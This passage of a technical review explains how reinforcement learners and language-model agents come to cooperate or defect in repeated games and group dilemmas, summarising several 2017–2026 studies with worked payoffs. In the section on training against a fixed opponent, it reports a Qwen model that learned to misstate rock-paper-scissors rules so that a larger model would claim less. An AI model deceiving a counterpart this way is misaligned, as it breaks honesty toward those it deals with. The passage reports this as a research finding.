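γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

In Geng and colleagues' simulations, b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, which gives a threshold of 1/3. With γ = 0.9, permanent cooperation in state A yields a total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. A player that defects once gets 5 immediately, 2 − 1 = 1 in the next round and 4 per round after that, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 40 = 38.3, which is 1.7 less than from cooperating. With γ = 0.2, defecting gains 1 now and loses only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 later, so it is the better choice.

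Unconditional cooperation can therefore be stable here, although it never is in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. The degraded state lowers the defector's next payoff, so the partner does not need to retaliate. But the damage has to be large enough. If b_B were 4.5, one round in the degraded state would lower the defector's payoff by only 0.5 even without discounting, and no discount factor would make cooperation worthwhile.

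Players can also cooperate in state A and defect in state B, which is much like grim trigger. If exploration is negligible, this strategy is stable when γ > c/b_A, which is 0.2 in the example. Players cannot use win-stay, lose-shift, because they can't tell from state B whether one player or both defected.

Exploration has only a modest effect on unconditional cooperation. Under Geng and colleagues' exact condition, exploration at ε = 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.37. Cooperating only in state A is as fragile as grim trigger and, like grim trigger, becomes unstable when players are very patient.

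Environmental feedback can sustain cooperation in this game, but with these payoffs mutual defection in both states also remains stable at every discount factor and exploration rate, so learners may not reach cooperation. With the same learning settings as in the repeated donation game, the learners started out preferring defection in both states and, on average over 100 runs, moved to unconditional cooperation. Geng and colleagues attribute this shift to the noise in small batches.

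### Why larger groups do worse

Geng and colleagues extend the model to groups of k players. Each player can contribute c to a shared pool, which is multiplied by r_A in the good state or r_B in the degraded state and then split equally among all k players. Geng and colleagues assume k > r_A > r_B > 1, so a contributor gets back less than it put in unless others contribute too.

The good state degrades with a probability equal to the share of players who defect. The degraded state recovers only if everyone contributes.

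Suppose the others always contribute. In the good state, a defector saves c but gives up r_A c/k, its share of the return on its own contribution. The net gain is c(1 − r_A/k). With probability 1/k, its defection also degrades the state, which lowers its next payoff by c(r_A − r_B). Contributing is better if

γ(r_A − r_B)/k > 1 − r_A/k

which rearranges to

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

This is the full condition for cooperation to be stable in both states when γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1 and exploration is close to zero. In the degraded state, a single defector is certain to prevent recovery. If γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, the resulting loss is at least c, which is more than a defector can gain. If it is less than 1, k must also be below r_B/(1 − γ(r_A − r_B)).

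Geng and colleagues' simulations used r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2, c = 1 and γ = 0.999. The side condition holds because 0.999 × 1.6 is about 1.6, and the limit on k is about 4.4.

| Group size k | Immediate gain from defecting in the good state | Expected later loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

In a larger group, each player gets back less of its own contribution and has less influence on the next state. Defecting therefore becomes more attractive and less risky. In simulations with 105 agents, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as group size increased.

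Making players more patient does not remove this limit, which approaches 2r_A − r_B (4.4 in the example) as γ approaches 1. Cooperating only in the good state can be stable in much larger groups, up to 18 players at γ = 0.9 and about 1,800 at γ = 0.999, because a single defection can then end cooperation permanently. This also makes cooperation fragile. If each player contributes by mistake 5% of the time in the degraded state, a group of three takes about 8,000 rounds on average to recover, and a group of five takes about 3.2 million.

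The effect of group size depends on the assumption that one defector does proportionally less damage in a larger group. If a single defection always degraded the good state, as in the two-player game, cooperation would be stable in a group of any size under the same side condition. Large groups are therefore at a disadvantage mainly when each member can do only a little damage.

This description fits Harvest fairly well. The density of apples gives agents visible evidence of past overharvesting, much as the state does in Geng and colleagues' model. But an agent that picks too many apples damages only part of the supply, the effects take time to appear, and the other four agents bear much of the loss. Unlike in the model, a patch with no apples left nearby never recovers within the episode, however well the agents cooperate afterwards.

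### Ordinary learners in 2026 studies

More recent studies still use ordinary learners as a baseline and mostly report the same failure. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) trained twelve policy-gradient learners in a version of Harvest and repeated the experiment 20 times. The ordinary learners scored lower on sustainability than agents trained with either of two methods that let them reward or penalise one another. Altmann and colleagues write that ordinary learners often fail to sustain cooperation because they adapt independently, which leads to mutual defection.

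In their game, as in Perolat and colleagues' experiment, tagging disables agents for 25 steps, so sustainability alone can't show whether agents are restraining themselves or keeping one another from harvesting. Episodes last only 250 steps, which leaves less time for overharvesting to affect the agents responsible.

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) studied two-player games, including a simplified version of Cleanup in which both agents see the whole state. They say that agents trained with standard algorithms end up defecting unless a partner trained with their method induces them to cooperate. So a small group and full information don't seem to be enough to produce cooperation. This is consistent with Geng and colleagues' finding that mutual defection remains stable even where cooperation is also stable.

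## Policy-gradient learners and language models

Most of the learners described so far estimate how much each action is worth and favour the one with the higher estimate. A policy-gradient learner instead directly adjusts the probability of taking each action, and developers train language models with such algorithms. Two policy-gradient learners usually learn to defect against each other. However, two studies from 2026 found that they can learn to cooperate without any change to their rewards, in one case because they learned at different speeds and in the other because they met a wide variety of partners.

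### Why the gradient points to defection

Suppose a policy-gradient learner cooperates in some state with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), where θ is the number it adjusts. Each visit to that state changes θ on average by

δ p(1 − p) [return from cooperating − return from defecting]

where δ is the step size and both returns are discounted totals against the partner's current policy.

A profitable defection immediately makes a policy-gradient learner more likely to defect, because the learner lacks a Q-learner's separate estimates for each action, which can go out of date. This difference may explain why only the Q-learners kept returning to cooperation in Wunder and colleagues' experiments.

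In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, James Wolfe and Joshua Plotkin work out when cooperating pays against a partner that responds only to the learner's last action. Let f be the partner's probability of cooperating after a defection, and let r, its reciprocity, be how much higher that probability is after cooperation. If the learner cooperates in a share x of rounds, the partner cooperates in a share f + rx in the long run. In the donation game, the learner's average payoff is therefore

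b(f + rx) − cx = bf + (br − c)x

Cooperating more often raises this payoff only if r is above c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, each cooperative choice lowers the learner's payoff by 1, and the partner's response adds 3r on average, which is 2.4 if r = 0.8 but only 0.6 if r = 0.2. If the learner discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, the condition becomes γbr > c, because the partner responds one round later.

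When both learners start out choosing at random, each has a reciprocity of about zero, so the gradient lowers each learner's probability of cooperating in every state. As a result, neither develops the reciprocity that would reward the other for cooperating.

### The 2017 baseline

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, provided the best-known example of this result. They mainly wanted to test a new method, LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its policy will affect its partner's next update. For comparison, they trained pairs of "naive learners", which follow the gradient of their own reward and treat the partner as fixed.

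The game had payoffs of T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, which are the payoffs of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, each reduced by 2. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. With γ = 0.96, cooperation would be worthwhile only if the partner's reciprocity were at least about 0.52.

Over 50 runs, the naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the payoff for mutual defection, and learned to defect in every state. They had exact gradients, so poor estimates of the returns can't explain their failure to cooperate. The standard deviation across runs was 0.14. One run of full cooperation and 49 of full defection would produce the same average and spread, so an occasional pair may have cooperated. LOLA agents averaged −1.06.

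A second version estimated the gradient from batches of 4,000 sampled games and also averaged −1.98. Naive learners did no better in the Coin Game. In this game, two agents move around a grid and get a point for each coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. The naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, which gives each agent an expected total of zero. They had recurrent networks, so a lack of memory doesn't explain this.

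Win-stay, lose-shift is never stable with the matrix game's payoffs or with the standard ones. The Q-learners that reached this strategy in other studies played games with a weaker temptation to defect, so the baseline doesn't show that policy-gradient learners would fail in every game where Q-learners succeed.

### Learners with different learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin found that a population of gradient learners can reach cooperation. They simulated 2,500 learners in a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Each learner started with random probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. It then repeatedly followed the exact gradient of its average payoff against the whole population.

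When all the learners had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population reached generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. Payoffs were then close to the best possible.

In both cases the learners first stop cooperating after a defection, because reciprocity in the starting population averages zero. A learner's reciprocity is then its probability of cooperating after cooperation. By this point fast learners have lost much of their reciprocity, but slow learners have changed little, and some still reciprocate strongly. If there are enough strong reciprocators, cooperating gives every learner a higher payoff than defecting, and the population moves to tit-for-tat.

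Forgiveness, the probability of cooperating after defection, then rises to about 1 − c/b, which is one half in this game. At that point r equals c/b, so the later gain from cooperating exactly offsets the immediate loss and the gradient is zero.

Learning rates could easily differ between systems built by different developers, so cooperation could plausibly arise this way by default. But the result depends on a large population that starts with many reciprocators. Wolfe and Plotkin cite earlier work in which two gradient learners typically failed to reach the best cooperative outcome when they learned only from each other.

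### Language models before and after training

Language models start with habits learned from human text and earlier training, so their first moves are not random. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that prompted models tended to cooperate and did not settle at the Nash equilibrium in two multi-round games, one about sharing network resources and one about firms choosing how much to produce. However, these models were not learning from their rewards.

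Piche and colleagues tested whether such habits persist through reinforcement learning. They trained several open-weight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds, with the standard payoffs and γ = 0.9. The prompts called the actions A and B and never named the game, so that the models would be less likely to repeat what they had read about it.

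The training algorithm was a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It plays a group of complete games and compares what followed each choice with what happened in the other games. For round t of game k, the advantage is

A = G(k, t) − average of G(m, t) over the other games m

where G is the discounted reward from round t onward. Training makes the text a model wrote in that round more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

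For example, suppose four games reach their last round. The model defects in two and cooperates in two, and in each pair its partner cooperates in one game and defects in the other. The model's rewards are 5 and 1 for defecting, and 3 and 0 for cooperating. The advantages are about 3.67 and −1.67 for defecting, and 1 and −3 for cooperating. The average advantage is 1 for defecting and −1 for cooperating, so training makes defection more likely.

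In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it during training. The other two games were about dividing items. In Split No-Comm, the players divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls without talking. Each type of item is worth either 1 or 10 per unit to each player, and both players can see these values. If their claims for a type of item add up to more than there is, they split it in proportion to their claims.

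In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines whether a player values each coin at 1 or 10, and the players exchange messages before making their claims. If both claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other. If the low-value player instead claims nothing, it loses 5 and its partner gains 50. The roles vary from round to round, so both players do better over time if each claims nothing when it has the low value.

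The Qwen models briefly scored above the greedy level in these two games and then fell back to it. Llama and Gemma started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents described their hands truthfully to each other but still claimed all the coins.

In the next table, each game is treated as a choice between greedy and cooperative play. The scores come from a variant of the experiment in which Qwen-2.5-7B also played against earlier versions of itself.

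| Game | T | R | P | S | Win-stay, lose-shift: γ above | γ in training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 (never stable) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Split No-Comm | 141.7 | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 83.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50.6 | 49.9 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 29.0 |

In each round of Trust-and-Split, defecting against a cooperator earned a player less than one extra point, while mutual greed lowered each player's score by more than 22 points. The models still learned to be greedy, so a weak long-term incentive to cooperate can't explain the outcome in all three games.

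The models could learn the cooperative policy. When Piche and colleagues rewarded each agent for the sum of both players' rewards, agents in Trust-and-Split scored 49.9 out of a possible 50. However, these agents were easy to exploit, and greedy agents scored 50.6 against them.

### Self-play, game length and the training set-up

One model controlled both players in these experiments, so the players were not strictly independent. Unlike the shared Q-table in Bertrand and colleagues' proof, a shared language model doesn't make both players switch together under GRPO, because each player samples its own action. In the four-game example, the partner was equally likely to cooperate whichever action the model took. The update compares actions against the partner's current behaviour and doesn't account for how changing the shared weights also changes the partner.

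In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma-2-2b independently with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another policy-gradient algorithm. Each copy had its own trainable weights and received the rules and both players' last actions as input. Over five runs, the pairs also converged to mutual defection, with an average payoff of 1.

Both studies used games of fixed length, which could encourage defection if the models learned to recognise the last round. Piche and colleagues found no difference when they made the length random. Garcia Segura and colleagues' agents played 20 rounds, but their prompts did not record how many rounds had passed. The naive learners of 2017 also defected in a game with no last round, so agents can learn to defect without knowing when the game will end.

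Short games might also matter because ten rounds give an agent little time to work out how its partner responds and then benefit from it. A random ending doesn't test this if the games remain short on average.

The instructions may also have contributed. The prompt for Split No-Comm describes the rounds as independent and tells the model to maximise its own total points, although this wording doesn't rule out reciprocity. Piche and colleagues also trained models with Advantage Alignment, a method that adds a term for the partner's interests to the update. In most runs, these models learned to punish greed and then return to cooperation.

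In the runs shown in the table, the model played half its games against an earlier version of itself, and every run still ended in greedy play. Earlier versions provide only limited variety, because they all come from the same training run and most may already be becoming greedier.

### Training against a fixed opponent

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B to play Trust-and-Split against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that did not learn during the experiment and was set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes misstated the rules of rock-paper-scissors, for example by stating that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and claimed less for itself. A single run against GPT-5 nano led to similar exploitation after about 150 steps.

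The same training algorithm produced cooperation against a fixed, reciprocating opponent trained with Advantage Alignment. The learner could not gain by exploiting this opponent and learned to cooperate. Q-learners had similarly learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat in the 1996 experiments. In all of these cases the learner finds a good response to its opponent, so its behavior depends on whether the opponent punishes defection. Two ordinary learners that start learning together usually do not punish each other's defection.

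### Cooperation through varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that ordinary independent learners can cooperate if they train against varied partners. Their agents had small recurrent networks that could use the full history of the current game. The game was again a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, played for 100 rounds.

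Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against fixed players. The researchers generated each fixed player by drawing five probabilities at random, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they faced.

One group of agents used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Another used a new method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in which an agent learns to predict the course of the game and simulates 15 rounds ahead before choosing an action. Over ten runs, both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learners.

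| Training partners | Told who the partner is? | Outcome between learners |
|---|---|---|
| Another learner and random players | No | Cooperation |
| Another learner only | No | Defection |
| Another learner and random players | Yes | Defection |

The second row shows that memory and long games aren't enough on their own. In the third row, the agents met the same variety of partners, but each agent was told either a random partner's exact probabilities or that its partner was a learner. An agent with this information can respond well to each random player without observing it first, and it can learn to defect against every learner while treating random players differently.

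### How adaptation could lead to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the result with a mechanism from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024). That paper proposed the mechanism for agents that observe their partners learning over several games. In Weis and colleagues' version, the adaptation takes place within a single game.

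The agent first learns to adapt to its opponent. A random player may ignore what the agent does, in which case defecting is best, or it may reciprocate enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Among random players that respond only to the agent's last action, about one in eight has a reciprocity above 1/2, the threshold at which cooperation is worthwhile in this game. Always defecting does badly against those players and always cooperating does badly against most of the others, so to do well against all of them, the agent has to work out during the game which kind it is facing. Weis and colleagues trained PPI agents against random players alone and confirmed that the agents quickly found good responses to several fixed strategies.

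An agent that adapts in this way can be extorted. An extortionate player rewards cooperation just enough to make it the partner's best choice, while keeping more of the gains for itself. Suppose it cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates earns 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 per round, more than the 0 it would get from mutual defection. The extortioner earns 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, more than the 1 it would get from full mutual cooperation.

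To test this step, Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to make the frozen one cooperate on unfair terms. PPI agents earned about 0.9 per round, and A2C agents about 1.25.

In the last step, two extortioners meet. If both used the strategy in the example, they would drift into mutual defection, because they don't always return cooperation and never forgive defection. But each would now gain by cooperating more, because a cooperative move costs 1 and the partner returns it 80% of the time, for an expected benefit of 1.6. In Wolfe and Plotkin's terms, the partner's reciprocity of 0.8 is above c/b. Each player's attempt to extort the other therefore gives the other a reason to cooperate more.

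When Weis and colleagues trained two extortionate PPI agents against each other, cooperation rose both within each game and over the course of training. A2C agents also became more cooperative at first, but in some runs they later returned to defection. The A2C agents that exploited a frozen partner behaved irregularly, which suggests that they had learned a more complicated strategy than simple extortion. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore stronger for PPI than for the standard A2C algorithm, although both kinds of agent cooperated in the full experiment.

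The explanation holds only if the random players remain in the training mix. Without them, an agent no longer needs to adapt during a game, so its partner gains nothing by trying to influence it.

Meulemans and colleagues had found a similar need for variety. In mixed groups, their learning-aware agents extorted naive learners, which updated their policies between games, and cooperated with each other. In groups without naive learners, they could not escape mutual defection. The ability to influence other learners therefore led to cooperation only when some partners could be visibly influenced.

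### Whether the random players count as design

Weis and colleagues left each agent's reward unchanged and gave it no model of how its partner learns, so in these respects the A2C agents are ordinary independent learners. But the researchers added the random players specifically to make the agents infer what their partners were like, and without those players the agents defected. The result is therefore not a default outcome under a strict definition.

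The researchers made other choices that may have helped. Random players took part in half of the games, their strategies covered the full range of memory-one behaviour, and nothing revealed who they were. The researchers compared this half share of random players with none, so the results don't establish how much variety is enough. For each A2C experiment, they searched over settings such as the learning rate and reported the best-performing combination, which makes it harder to know how often a developer with no interest in cooperation would get the same result.

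Training partners could also vary without anyone intending to encourage cooperation. A trading or negotiating agent might train against software from many companies, some of it fixed and some still learning. The experiment is good evidence that such a mixture can change the outcome, but real partners would not be drawn at random from all possible strategies. If most of them ignored what the agent did, defecting against everyone might work well enough that the agent never learned to adapt. In many markets the agent would also know whom it was dealing with, and in the experiment that knowledge was enough to prevent cooperation.

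Weis and colleagues suggest that language models might cooperate for similar reasons, because they train on very diverse material and already adapt to what they read. Piche and colleagues' models had the same background, yet they became greedy when their only partners were versions of themselves. Diverse earlier training therefore doesn't seem to substitute for diverse partners during reinforcement learning. Neither study trained language models against random players in long games, which would be the most direct test.

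### Language models that write strategies

Some studies of language-model agents do not train them against other agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three group games and then turn them into code. They requested either a "collective" attitude, which favours the group, or a "selfish" one. Each program could respond to earlier rounds, but its rules stayed fixed.

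In the public goods game, a contribution costs 1 and the group shares a return of 2. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, players harvest a common resource that can run out. Every game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table shows the group's welfare near the end of the simulations, from 0% (the worst possible total reward) to 100% (the best). The share of users who chose the collective attitude is in brackets.

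| Group size | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% (40%) | 57% (18%) | 91% (56%) |
| 64 | 4% (11%) | 23% (9%) | 15% (19%) |

Selfish strategies took over in large groups, and welfare collapsed. As in Geng and colleagues' model, contributors to the public good get back a smaller share of their own contribution in a larger group. The share here is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point out that cooperators are less likely to be grouped only with each other when groups are large. If half the users are collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, and their high payoffs encourage others to copy them. A group of 64 with no selfish users would almost never form by chance.

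The collapse resembles the drift to greed in Piche and colleagues' experiments, but it comes from simulated users switching between fixed strategies by comparing payoffs. The researchers chose the two attitudes in advance, so the study doesn't measure how the models would play without being instructed to adopt one. The models also responded differently to the same instruction. In the public goods game, groups using only Gemini's selfish strategies still achieved good welfare, while those using only GPT's came close to the worst possible result.
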